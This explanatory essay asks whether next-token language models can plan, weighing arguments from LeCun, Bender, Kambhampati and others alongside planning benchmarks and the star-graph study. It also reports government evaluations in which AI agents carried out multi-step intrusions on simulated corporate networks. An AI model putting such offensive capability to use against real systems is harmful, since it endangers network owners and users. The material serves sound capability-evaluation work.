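# Whether next-token predictors can plan and carry out multi-step cyberattacks

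## Next-token prediction, planning and multi-step attacks

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, takes in text and computes the probability that each word or word-piece in its vocabulary comes next. Developers first train the model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents, and the finished model still produces its answers one piece at a time. Many people conclude that a language model cannot plan or pursue a goal in any serious sense because it only predicts what comes next.

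Breaking into a computer network seems to require planning. Intruders have to get in, find out what lies beyond, and use what they find on one machine to reach another, sometimes over days. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published a result that is hard to reconcile with the conclusion that next-token predictors cannot plan. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that a model from the company Anthropic completed a simulated 32-step attack in 3 of its 10 attempts. By September, explainers such as PBS News' *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* (2026) were covering the subject for general audiences. Either such attacks take less planning than they appear to, or the fact that a model predicts the next token does not show that it cannot plan.

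### How a model predicts text

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. In *Large Language Models*, Baptista, Stuart and Tran (2026) illustrate the usual way of choosing tokens with the string "abcababc". The most common adjacent pair is "ab", and replacing it with a new symbol, "d", gives "dcddc". The most common pair is then "dc", and replacing it with "e" gives "ede", which has three symbols instead of the original eight. Applied to a large body of English text, the same procedure produces a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, in which most of the common words are single tokens.

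A model assigns a probability to a whole text by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on everything before it. This is the chain rule of probability:

$$p(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

In a hypothetical collection of documents, 50% read "pick a pear", 30% read "pick an apple" and 20% read "pick a plum". Every document starts with "pick", so that token has probability 1. The next token is "a" with probability 0.7 or "an" with probability 0.3. After "pick a", the token "pear" has probability 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71. The product 1 × 0.7 × (0.5/0.7) is 0.5, which is the share of documents that read "pick a pear".

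The chain rule holds for every probability distribution over texts, including texts by people who knew the ending before they wrote the opening line, so expressing a distribution as next-token probabilities loses no information. In the fruit example, the correct probability for "an" is 0.3 only because an apple follows 30% of the time, so an accurate prediction of the article depends on a noun that has not appeared yet. This shows that predicting one token is compatible with taking account of later ones. It does not prove that good prediction requires looking ahead, because a model could also get the probability right by storing the frequency of "an", without representing an apple.

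Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so as to reduce the next-token loss:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

θ stands for the parameters, and the sum runs over every position in the training text. Suppose a half-trained model gives the three tokens of "pick a pear" the probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4. Its loss on that text is about 1.7 (using natural logarithms). With the correct probabilities, the loss would be about 0.7. The average loss cannot reach zero, because more than one fruit follows "pick a" in the collection.

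Baptista and colleagues derive this objective from a measure of how far the model's distribution over whole sequences lies from the real one. The chain rule splits that measure into the next-token terms above plus a constant that the model cannot affect. Minimising the next-token loss is therefore the same problem as matching the distribution of entire texts, so the objective does not reward only short-sighted guesses. A sufficiently flexible model at the exact minimum would reproduce the true probabilities at every position. Real networks have limited size and limited data, and the derivation does not show how close they get. It also leaves out a difference between training and use. Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Looking beyond the next token* that the model always conditions on the true preceding text during training (a practice known as teacher forcing), whereas in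 use it has to continue from its own output.

To generate text, software either draws a token at random according to the model's probabilities or takes the most likely one. It appends that token to the text and runs the model again. In the fruit example, if the software draws "an", the fruit must be an apple. The model cannot erase a token, but it can add a correction later.

### From text to action

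This training alone produces a base model, which does not behave much like a chatbot. University of New Mexico's *How language models are trained* (2026) compares two versions of one small model on the same prompt, in which someone feels overwhelmed with work and asks what to do. The base version continues the text, while the version with further training answers the person.

That further training takes two main forms, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In fine-tuning, developers use the same next-token loss on a smaller, chosen set of texts, such as examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model generates whole outputs, and training makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. An output might score well by solving a task, for instance. People who say "a language model" nearly always mean a system trained in both ways, and arguments about base models may not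 apply to it.

Even so, the model only outputs text. Ordinary software around it, called the scaffold, turns that text into action. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant. When a user asks Codex to add a diagram to a project's documentation, for example, the scaffold builds a prompt from general instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the working folder and the user's request. The model may then output a tool request in an agreed format, such as a request to open a file. The scaffold carries out the tool request, adds the result to the end of the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats, possibly hundreds of times, until the model outputs an ordinary message to the user instead of a tool request. A language model running in such a loop is called an agent.

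The chain rule still applies, and each query yields probabilities for the next token given the earlier ones. But some of those earlier tokens now record what happened on a computer. The likely continuation after an error message differs from the one after a success, and that is enough for the system to react to events.

The loop makes it harder to tell how much of the planning the model did. A scaffold may supply memory. When the history grows too long for the model's context window, the maximum amount of text it can take in at once, Codex replaces the history with a condensed version. A scaffold may also give the model a list of stages to work through, in which case part of the planning is already done. Evaluators find it hard to separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI's study with the security company Irregular,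 the testers said they could not put precise figures on either. But some models gained more from longer runs than others under the same type of scaffold, so the scaffold cannot account for all of the results.

### What "just a next-token predictor" asserts

The phrase combines three claims: that the model produces text one token at a time, that its developers trained it to predict the next token, and that it therefore cannot do certain things, such as planning.

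The claim about output is true of nearly all widely used language models. Baptista and colleagues describe an alternative, diffusion models, which work on a whole block of text at once. The claim about training is true of base models but incomplete for other models. Only the claim about capability matters to someone defending a network, and it does not follow from the others without a further premise.

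Chess players make one move at a time and people speak one word at a time, yet both can plan ahead. So if the premise is that a system which commits to one item at a time cannot choose it for the sake of later ones, it is false as a general rule. The premise might instead be that the training objective determines what goes on inside the system, which the blogger Scott Alexander disputes in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*. Evolution shaped human beings for survival and reproduction, he points out, but a person doing arithmetic is not thinking about either. His best evidence is an Anthropic study of how its model Claude predicts where a line of text will break, which is literally next-token prediction. The researchers found that Claude does this with a geometrical method of tracking and comparing character counts, not by tallying which token tends to follow which.

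A better premise would be the empirical claim that next-token training fails to instil planning in practice, whatever it might do in principle. Thankaraj and colleagues report one such argument, that teacher forcing lets models rely on local patterns and miss long-range dependencies. Researchers have tested this premise experimentally.

None of this shows that language models do plan. *Against LLM reductionism* argues that nobody knows which advanced capabilities next-token training can produce, so confident claims about what must or cannot happen inside a model deserve suspicion. Calling a model a next-token predictor does not establish whether it plans, so evidence has to settle the question.

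### What planning is, and where it could happen

In *The actor's view of automated planning and acting*, Ghallab, Nau and Traverso (2014) informally describe planning as choosing and organising actions for some purpose, which they say requires an ability to predict what the actions will do. More precisely, to plan is to choose actions because of the states they are expected to lead to. A system that follows a memorised routine may reach the same result as one that plans, but the expected outcome plays no part in its choice of steps. Philosophers disagree about what else planning requires, including whether it needs anything like belief or intention.

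Plans need not be complete. Ghallab and colleagues give the example of a traveller going from Trento in Italy to Canberra, who books the long flight in advance but leaves open where to have lunch in Milan. The traveller works out the platform, carriage and seat for "take the train" only once the journey has begun, and may have to replan the last leg after a delay in Hong Kong. *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a textbook by Ghallab, Nau and colleagues (2025), likewise describes a plan as consisting of abstract actions, each of which the agent must still decide how to perform. Requiring a model to settle every step of an attack in advance would therefore be too strict a test of planning, and human experts do not work that way either.

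A language-model agent could plan in written reasoning. Current models often write a long passage of working before they answer or act, and Codex has a tool whose only function is to record and update a task plan. Such plans are easy to inspect, but a model can produce a sensible-looking plan because such plans are common in its training text, and then act on some other basis. To show that the written plan matters, researchers have to show that changing it changes the actions.

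Planning could also take place inside the network, before any token of the plan appears. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) calls this latent planning and defines it as internal representations of future outputs that causally shape what the model generates. Meeting this definition requires evidence that the model holds information about future outputs and that it uses this information. Evidence of use generally comes from experiments that alter the internal activity and observe how the output changes. The planning studied in this research tends to reach only a short distance ahead. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) describes earlier work in which researchers recovered likely tokens four places ahead from inside GPT-2, a small early model. A single attempt at a simulated attack can use up to 100 million tokens, so even firm evidence of internal planning over a few words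 or lines would leave most of the attempt unexplained.

The remaining candidate is the loop of acting and revising. An agent tries something, the result enters its context, and the agent uses it to choose the next action. Over many rounds this can look very much like the traveller's continual replanning. It can also be trial and error, in which no step depends on expectations about later ones, and success alone does not show which of the two the agent is doing.

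### How evaluators test for multi-step attacks

A multi-step attack is an intrusion whose later steps depend on what earlier steps found or gained. Thirty unconnected puzzles would not qualify, however hard each one was. In a simplified case, suppose an attack has 32 steps, each succeeds 95% of the time, and any failure ends the attempt. The whole attack then succeeds about 19% of the time, or about 3% if each step succeeds 90% of the time. These numbers are too pessimistic because real agents can usually try again, but they show how much success depends on noticing a failure and recovering from it.

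For years the standard test was the capture-the-flag task, a self-contained security puzzle in which the model finds and exploits a weakness to retrieve a hidden string, the "flag". These tasks are cheap to run and easy to score, but AISI observes that even expert-level ones test particular skills in isolation. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk on why the institute builds its own tests, also criticized such puzzles for being unrealistic and too simple, and for largely leaving out the monitoring a defended network would have.

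A cyber range is a simulated computer network built for practising or testing attacks. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes two ranges, a corporate network that takes 32 steps to overcome and an industrial control system that takes 7. Evaluators count the steps completed, so they can measure partial progress, unlike with a puzzle that is only passed or failed. Comparisons with human effort are rough. AISI estimated in that paper that an expert would need 14 hours for the corporate range, but its later account of Claude Mythos Preview gave 20 hours. The ranges were also easier than many real targets, because they had no active defenders and the testers did not penalise the model for actions that would have set off an alarm. The testers chose the target, directed the model to attack it and gave the model access to the network.

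Every result of this kind also depends on the token budget, the number of tokens a model may use in one attempt. AISI and Irregular found that success rates on their hacking tasks rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. Around 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the testers raised the limit from 10 million tokens to 50 million. At that limit an average attempt still cost only about $10. Extra budget had rarely helped earlier models, because they lost track of their situation, recovered badly from failures and planned poorly over long stretches. The newer models' ability to use a long run does not by itself show that they plan, because a larger budget allows more wrong turns as well as longer chains of dependent steps. A model that solves a task after 40 million tokens may have carried out a plan, or it may have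 made many failed guesses before a good one.

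## 2021 to 2023: the claim that text predictors cannot plan

Before anyone had tested a model on a long simulated attack, researchers based their arguments about planning on how models work and on puzzles with a few coloured blocks. The best-known phrase in the dispute, "stochastic parrot", comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), which is mainly about subjects other than planning. Bender, Gebru and colleagues asked whether language models could be too big, and discussed the energy used in training, biases in web text, and the harm that fluent machine-written text can do when nobody is accountable for its accuracy. In her lecture slides, *On the dangers of stochastic parrots* (2022), Bender describes the paper as a survey and position paper with no new experiments.

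### Form and meaning

A language pairs forms, such as the word "pear", with meanings, such as the fruit. Bender and colleagues argued that a language model's training data contains only forms, so the model has no access to meaning. They concluded that its high scores on tests of language understanding must have another source. As evidence that no understanding was taking place, they cited experiments in which researchers removed accidental cues from the test questions. They defined a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to how such forms usually combine. Readers find the result coherent because people automatically look for an intention behind any text.

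The later slogan ("it's just a stochastic parrot, so it can't do that") turned a claim about what a model's output means into a claim about what the system can accomplish. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" recognised that meaningless text can do harm. One of its examples is a model that fills extremist message boards with posts by invented sympathisers, which works whether or not the model understands them. The same is true of hacking, because a computer executes a valid command even if the system that produced it meant nothing by it.

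The paper does bear on planning in one sentence, where it claims that a model's text is not grounded in "any model of the world" or in an intention to communicate. A planner needs some expectation of what its actions will do, so a system with no model of the world could not plan. But the reason it gives for this claim is that the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener, which mostly concerns communication. A system could learn from text alone how computers respond to commands without trying to communicate. Whether models do learn this is an empirical question that the form-and-meaning argument, which Bender restated in 2026, does not settle.

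### Compounding errors

Yann LeCun, who was then chief AI scientist at Meta, made a more direct case. Slides for a July 2023 talk at MIT by LeCun (2023) declare that autoregressive models, which produce one token after another, "are doomed". Let e be the probability that any given token takes the output outside the set of correct answers. The probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is then:

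$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n$$

This goes to zero as n grows, however small e is, and halving e only doubles the length the model can manage. LeCun's Harvard lecture *Objective-Driven AI* (2024) calls the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

If n counts the steps of an attack, the formula is the one behind the earlier 32-step example, where an error rate of 5% gave a 19% chance of success. An error rate of 1% gives a 72% chance. If n counts tokens, as LeCun intended, the chances are much lower. Miranda (2026) calculates in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* that the chance of a correct answer halves about every 70 tokens at an error rate of 1% per token, and about every 700 at 0.1%. One simulated attack can take 100 million tokens. To have an even chance of getting through them, a model could make no more than one fatal error per 144 million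 tokens or so, on average.

The algebra is correct, as Miranda says, so the dispute is over whether it describes real systems. It assumes that the error rate is the same at every step, that errors are independent, and that errors are never corrected.

Repair makes the largest difference. If a model errs on 5% of steps but catches and fixes nine in ten of those errors, only 0.5% of steps contain an uncorrected error, and the chance of completing 32 steps rises from 19% to 85%. Miranda suggests treating the system as either on track or off track at each step. If it goes off track with probability e and returns with probability r, the chance of being on track settles at r/(e + r) instead of falling to zero. With e = 0.05 and r = 0.5, that is about 91%, however long the task. Miranda proposes testing whether real systems with a reliable checker follow this curve or the one that falls to zero,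 but has not published measurements.

The success rate of a long attack also depends on whether errors are independent. A model might make no errors on half of the networks it attacks, because it knows that kind of network well, and err on 10% of steps on the other half. Its average error rate would be 5%, but it would complete about 52% of 32-step attacks without correcting any errors, because its errors would be concentrated in attacks that would mostly fail anyway.

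The e in LeCun's formula has to be the rate of mistakes that the model never recovers from, because a model that makes a mistake and then corrects it has still given a correct answer. That rate can't be inferred from how often a model says something wrong. The formula shows that unrecoverable errors make long tasks fail, which is close to a tautology, but it doesn't show how common those errors are.

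A fuller version of the argument does not assume that errors are independent. In *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"*, a 2023 forum discussion, a defender of LeCun starts from the mismatch between training and use that teacher forcing creates. In the defender's example, a model annotating a chess game writes that the queen was captured when it wasn't. Chess books do not contain that sort of mistake, so the model is now working from text unlike its training data. It takes the false statement as true and plays worse from there, so one error makes the next more likely. The same participant tried a game against GPT-4, which played legal and decent chess for about 30 moves, then lost track of the board and suggested three illegal moves.

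The main reply in that discussion was that models reasoning in writing sometimes notice and correct a wrong answer, so the probability of error can fall as the text gets longer. LeCun's defender accepted this for factual errors but argued instead that machine-written text becomes exponentially less probable as a sample of human writing as it gets longer, so the model moves further and further from its training data. This is a real worry about reliability, but text that is improbable as human writing can still be correct, and an intrusion can succeed without resembling a human one.

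LeCun acknowledged in a 2024 interview that independence is a strong assumption, according to *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025). But he repeated the same conclusion in September 2025, as PPC Land reported in *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

The formula reflects LeCun's view that a planner uses a world model to predict the results of imagined actions and searches for a sequence of actions that meets its objective. The lecture's example is a trip from an office at New York University to Paris. The traveller needs to get to the airport, which requires a taxi, which requires going down to the street. A language model uses a fixed amount of computation on each token and has no separate component for such a search. This is a fair description of how it produces a single token, but it is less clear that it limits a model that writes thousands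 of tokens of reasoning before it answers, because every extra token adds computation.

### Stacking blocks

LeCun's slide on planning pointed to a group at Arizona State University that had been directly testing whether language models can plan. *PlanBench* (2022), the group's collection of planning problems for language models, is best known for Blocksworld, a long-standing favourite of planning researchers. Coloured blocks stand on a table or on one another. A hand can lift one block at a time, and only if nothing is on top of it. Suppose a red block is on a blue one and the goal is to have blue on red. The solution is to lift red, put it on the table, lift blue and stack it on red. The first two moves achieve no part of the goal and serve only to make the last two possible.

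Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, gave models 600 such problems with three to five blocks. Software executed each proposed plan and accepted it only if every move was legal and the last one reached the goal. With one worked example in the prompt, GPT-3 solved 6 of the 600, GPT-3.5 solved 37 and GPT-4 solved 206. Without the example, GPT-4 solved 210, or 35%. After further training on 1,000 solved problems, GPT-3 solved only 122. Of 50 people who each tried one problem, 39 (78%) found a valid plan.

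Around 39% of GPT-4's plans still missed the goal when the checker ignored whether moves were legal and whether they undid earlier progress, so illegal moves did not explain all the failures.

Valmeekam and colleagues then changed the names in the problems. "Pick up" became "attack", "unstack" became "feast", and the term for a block on the table became "planet". The prompt still explained the rules in full, so the problems were logically identical, and the change would not affect a conventional planning program. Without a worked example, GPT-4 produced 1 correct plan, down from 210 with the original names. With random strings as names, it produced none. The researchers concluded that the model had been matching patterns, because a change of names should not affect reasoning.

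This is strong evidence about GPT-4, but it is limited as a general test of planning, since a smaller drop might show only that familiar names help. The human volunteers worked with the ordinary names, so there is no human score on the renamed puzzles. The distinction may also matter little to someone defending a network, because real computer systems mostly use the familiar names.

### Suggesting and checking

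*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) turned these results into a general position. It describes a language model as a huge but unreliable memory that retrieves things resembling plans. Planning, according to the paper, requires both knowing the available actions and assembling them so that they don't interfere with each other, and models are good only at the first. That isn't enough for Blocksworld, but it is enough for a wedding plan, because nobody follows the plan literally and people fix the clashes themselves.

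Their proposal, LLM-Modulo, has the model suggest plans and outside checkers verify them. The checkers return criticisms, the model tries again, and only plans that pass are accepted. The group had already tried a simple version on 50 Blocksworld problems that GPT-4 had failed, feeding the checker's error messages back to the model. GPT-4 then solved 41 of them within 15 rounds, needing fewer than four on average. On the renamed puzzles it solved only 5 of 50. Asking a model to criticise its own answers did not work as a substitute. In a related test on colouring graphs, self-criticism made GPT-4's results worse because the model failed to recognise its own correct answers.

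A hacking agent already has something like this arrangement. Kambhampati and colleagues count simulators, and even simple calls to an operating system, as outside verification. The machine under attack provides this, since a failed command usually produces an error. However, this feedback is much more limited than a Blocksworld checker's, because it covers only the latest step, and a command can succeed without bringing the intruder closer to the goal.

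The claim that "LLMs can't plan" applied only to a model working alone. A successful agent would not refute it, because its supporters could credit the success to the model and its environment together. They may be right about where the planning happens, but a network defender still faces the two combined. Kambhampati and colleagues were uneasy about agents because they thought acting without the ability to plan was "surely a recipe for unpleasant consequences".

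### What happened to the scores

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before answering. The Arizona State group tested it immediately. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) argued that ordinary chatbots still failed and that approximate retrieval alone could not solve planning in general. It treated o1 as a different kind of system, a "large reasoning model". *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) gives fuller results, which the table compares with earlier ones. The first three rows come from prompts with one worked example.

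| Model | Ordinary names | Misleading names | Random names | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 1% | 0% | 0.2% | Valmeekam and colleagues |
| GPT-4 | 34% | 4% | 2% | Valmeekam and colleagues |
| Claude 3 Opus | 48% | 1% | not given | Kambhampati and colleagues |
| o1-preview | 98% | 53% | 37% | *Planning in Strawberry Fields* |

By the following year some models had nearly perfect scores on the test. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini-3-flash, working alone, averaged about 97% on four PlanBench sets, two of them with disguised names. Progress was uneven, though. GPT-5.4 did much worse alone than with the planning software the paper proposes, and the smaller GPT-5-mini averaged 77%, with large differences between tasks.

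Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) ran the hardest comparison so far, in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*. They generated 360 new problems of eight kinds, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks, and gave the models no tools. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, and the best conventional planner, which had half an hour per problem, solved 234. GPT-5 solved 205, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-3.5 solved none. When random strings replaced the names in the problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231, while GPT-5 fell to 152 and GPT-4.1 to zero.

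In its written reasoning, Gemini regularly recognised the disguised puzzle from its structure on four of the eight kinds of problem, so memory of similar puzzles may have helped. On the other four it never did, yet it lost only seven problems there in total, which is hard to explain as retrieval of familiar text. The conventional planners did far better on some kinds of problem, such as coordinating planetary rovers (31 solved against 16), and they needed a tiny fraction of the computing power.

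One of GPT-5's valid plans, for an elevator-scheduling problem, had 1,729 steps. If a model had a 1% chance of making an uncorrected error at each step, its chance of producing a valid plan that long would be about one in 35 million. GPT-5 presumably had a much lower error rate on that problem, corrected its mistakes while reasoning, or both. Repeating a routine can solve much of an elevator-scheduling problem, so this one long plan is limited evidence of planning ability.

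Names still matter for some models. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) gave Qwen 2.5-72B, an older model, the same 40 Blocksworld problems with more and more of the terms renamed. Its success rate fell from 67.5% to 40%, although the shortest solution to every problem stayed the same. The sample is small, but the direction of the change fits the earlier findings.

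The claim that language models cannot plan no longer holds, at least for planning of this kind. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) likewise treats it as a claim about early models that does not apply to current frontier models. These scores do not show whether next-token training alone would have been enough, because Corrêa and colleagues attribute GPT-5's large improvement to its specific training for reasoning problems. The puzzles also come with a complete list of possible actions and their effects, much of which an intruder has to discover along the way. However, an intruder can try an action and see what happens, which a model writing out a whole Blocksworld plan cannot do.

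### The case that prediction could produce goals

While some researchers were collecting failures, others argued that next-token prediction should produce something like goal-directed behaviour. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) observed that the internet as a whole contradicts itself, but most individual documents come from someone with particular beliefs and aims. A model will therefore predict the rest of a document better if it infers what sort of author wrote it. Andreas claimed that models sometimes infer partial representations of an author's beliefs, desires and intentions, and that these representations influence the text the models generate.

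A toy experiment illustrates both. Andreas generated an artificial encyclopedia of 10,000 articles, each a list of ten statements. Some authors believed one set of statements, some believed another, and some believed everything in both. The articles had no author labels. After training a small network to predict the text, Andreas examined its internal state at the fifth statement and could identify the type of author with 98% accuracy on new articles. Setting the network's starting state to the average for the first type of author made it write like that author in 89% of samples. The network was trained only to predict text, and it learned to represent the type of author because that helped it predict.

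Andreas found a similar pattern in earlier work by Radford and colleagues, who trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews. A single unit in the network tracked whether a review was favourable, and setting that unit to a high or low value controlled the tone of what the network wrote.

This is a serious reply to the claim that a system trained on form can have nothing to do with intentions. It is weaker as a reply about planning, because choosing statements that suit an author's opinions is not the same as choosing an action because of the state it will lead to. Andreas says that the encyclopedia model as a whole is clearly not an agent, though it can act like one given the right internal state. The argument would extend to planning if a model inferred the goal behind a series of actions and predicted the next action from that goal. If a scaffold then executed the predicted action, the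 difference between predicting a goal-directed agent and being one would matter less.

The 2022 essay "Simulators", by the pseudonymous writer janus, compares a trained model to the laws of physics and the characters in its text to things that exist under those laws. The laws of physics have no goals, but they govern creatures that do. Similarly, a model could have no preference among outcomes and still produce a character that pursues one. On this view, "does the model have goals?" is a badly posed question, and failing to find a goal in the model as a whole would not rule out harm from a character that acts as if it had one.

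Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued in 2023 that predicting text can require more ability than writing it. One example is a web page that lists large numbers, each followed by the two primes that multiply to give it. Someone can write the page by choosing primes and multiplying them, but predicting the primes that follow each number requires factoring it, which is far harder. Similarly, scientists writing the results section of a paper only have to report what happened, while a perfect predictor would have to know it in advance. So although people wrote the training text, predicting it can require more than human ability.

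Yudkowsky's point about the task is correct, but it doesn't establish how much of the task a real model masters. One critic gave the example of rock, paper, scissors in which a player sees the opponent's move in advance, but strongly encrypted. Perfect play would require breaking the encryption, but a player can win a third of the time without any skill. Another pointed out that a model with limited capacity will use it on text that is easier to predict, not on learning to factor numbers. Yudkowsky's argument removes a reason to think that text predictors could never plan better than people, but it isn't evidence that any particular model plans.

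### What each view implied for a long attack

None of these writers forecast a success rate for a 32-step intrusion, but their views imply different outcomes. Bender and colleagues' argument about meaning implies neither success nor failure. Their stronger remark about models of the world suggests that an agent would fail once a network differed from the descriptions in the agent's training text. If LeCun's argument is right, the chance of success should fall exponentially as the attempt gets longer, and the model should not recover from a mistake. Kambhampati and colleagues would have expected a model to fail if it had to write out the whole attack in advance, but to do better if the target's responses corrected it along the way, provided the software was familiar.

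The views of Andreas, janus and Yudkowsky allow for a model to succeed if the context leads it to continue as a competent intruder would, and to fail whenever it loses track of what that intruder knows. Because these views are compatible with both success and failure, either result supports them only modestly.

The result from April 2026, three completed attacks in ten attempts, does not clearly distinguish between these views. LeCun's formula gives a 30% success rate over 32 steps if the model makes an unrecoverable error on 3.7% of them. A model that errs on 15% of steps and repairs three errors in four would do about equally well. The effect of longer runs is more informative. If one token in a thousand caused an unrecoverable error, almost no attempt would still be on course after 10,000 tokens, and AISI's agents could not have solved the tasks that they solved only with budgets above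 10 million tokens. Errors in these runs must therefore be extremely rare or largely recoverable, and the second is much more plausible. This weakens LeCun's argument but not Kambhampati's, which allows for recovery through outside feedback. An agent would challenge Kambhampati's view if it chose well where feedback does not guide it, for example by taking a step that becomes useful only much later.

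## 2024 to 2026: what the training objective can and cannot teach

LeCun's compounding-error formula describes how long a model's output stays correct, assuming the model predicts each token fairly well. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) examined whether next-token training produces a good predictor in the first place. They designed a puzzle that a few lines of code can solve, and found that models trained the ordinary way did no better on it than guessing.

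### Two ways to fail

"Next-token prediction" covers both teacher forcing, in which the model trains on the true earlier tokens, and autoregressive generation, in which it continues from its own output. If a model generating a route takes a wrong turn at the third step, it has to continue from the wrong place. It never has to do this under teacher forcing, because the text before the fourth step always contains the right turn.

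Compounding errors arise when a model generates text. If the model has learned a good plan but makes a mistake while writing it out, software can check each step, go back and try again. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that a failure in training is more serious, because a model that never learned which step to take has no plan for the software to recover. They also show that each failure can occur without the other. On their puzzle, the models usually got the first step wrong and then made almost no further mistakes, so the errors were not caused by the length of the answer.

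### The star-graph task

The puzzle is a star-shaped network with several arms extending from a central hub. In the five-arm version, each arm is a chain of four nodes, which makes 21 nodes including the hub. Every node has a number. The model receives all 20 connections in random order, along with the numbers of the hub and the node at the end of one arm. It has to write the route from the hub to that end node.

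Suppose the hub is 17, the target is 29, and the correct route is 17, 42, 8, 63, 29. The list contains the connections 17→42, 42→8, 8→63 and 63→29, scattered among 16 connections from the other arms.

Writing 8 after 42 takes no foresight, because only one connection starts at 42. The same is true of the next two steps. But five connections start at 17, and the model can't tell from those alone which arm ends at 29. To choose 42, it has to work out the rest of the arm before writing any of it. *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks* (2026) describes this single next-token prediction as requiring lookahead along the arm.

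The easiest method is to work backwards. The only connection to 29 comes from 63, the only one to 63 comes from 8, and the only one to 8 comes from 42, so finding the first step takes three lookups.

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained models on 200,000 such puzzles. They drew the node numbers at random for each puzzle, so remembering old routes would not help with new ones. The test puzzles had the same shape and size as the training puzzles, so a failure could not be due to unfamiliar or longer problems.

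### What the models learned instead

Teacher forcing splits the route into separate prediction problems. After the first step, the input already contains the previous node on the correct route, so the model only has to find the connection that starts there and copy its other end. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues, just as the model relies on the correct nodes in its input.

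A model learns copying quickly because it is simple. The copied steps then contribute almost nothing to the loss, so only the first step still pushes the model towards the backward method. A model that copies perfectly but gives the five arms equal probability at the first step has a loss of log 5, or about 1.61, per puzzle, compared with zero for a model that traces the route backwards.

The loss therefore favours the backward method, but the method can still be hard to find. Suppose training has to pick each of the three lookups from ten candidate operations. There are 1,000 combinations, and a single wrong lookup leads to an arbitrary node. Getting two of the three right produces no better answers than getting none right, so partial progress doesn't lower the loss. Bachmann and Nagarajan prove, under certain assumptions, that the time needed to learn from the first step alone grows exponentially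 with the number of lookups.

The researchers tested three models: a small transformer (the standard architecture for language models), GPT-2 large (already trained on ordinary text) and Mamba (which has a different architecture). On new five-arm puzzles, all three found the correct route about 20% of the time, the same as guessing. With two arms they scored about 49%, and with ten arms between 8% and 10%. Yet they had fitted the five-arm training puzzles perfectly, so they must have memorised the first steps of those puzzles. Training the models that needed less compute for up to 500 passes through the data made no difference.

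Two further experiments support this explanation. In the first, Bachmann and Nagarajan supplied a randomly chosen first step and let the models continue. On five-arm puzzles, the models followed that arm to its end at least 99.5% of the time, regardless of the target. In the second, they trained GPT-2 large to predict only the first step, with the rest of the route removed, and it scored only 18.9%. The first step is therefore hard to learn in isolation. Copying removes the help that the rest of the route could have given, rather than distracting the model from a step it would otherwise learn.

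### Training changes that fixed the failure

The simplest fix was to reverse the route and have the model write 29 first and 17 last. Every step was then a lookup, and models trained with ordinary next-token prediction solved the puzzle almost perfectly. So the networks could learn the backward method when they wrote the route in that order.

The other fix, which Bachmann and Nagarajan call teacherless training, kept the original order but replaced the true route in the input with dummy tokens. The model therefore had to predict every node from the list of connections alone. The table gives the results for five arms.

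| Model | Ordinary training | Teacherless training | Reversed route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | 19.1% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-2 large | 19.4% | 99.0% | 99.6% |
| Mamba | 20.2% | 0% | 99.1% |

During teacherless training, GPT-2 large became accurate on the later nodes of the route before the earlier ones, as expected if it was learning to work backwards from the target. But the method was fragile. The other two models could not fit the training puzzles, and GPT-2 large scored zero when the puzzle had 20 arms or much longer arms.

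*How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) gives a theoretical account of why predicting several tokens at once helps. For a two-layer transformer and a very small star graph, it finds that training produces a two-stage backward procedure in which the model first attends to the end node and then follows the connections that point to it.

Bachmann and Nagarajan found the same effect outside graphs when they trained a small transformer to add three-digit numbers. Each carry affects the digit to its left, so people add from the right, but the model normally has to write the leftmost digit first. The model needed fewer examples with teacherless training than with ordinary training, and fewer still when it wrote the answer in reverse.

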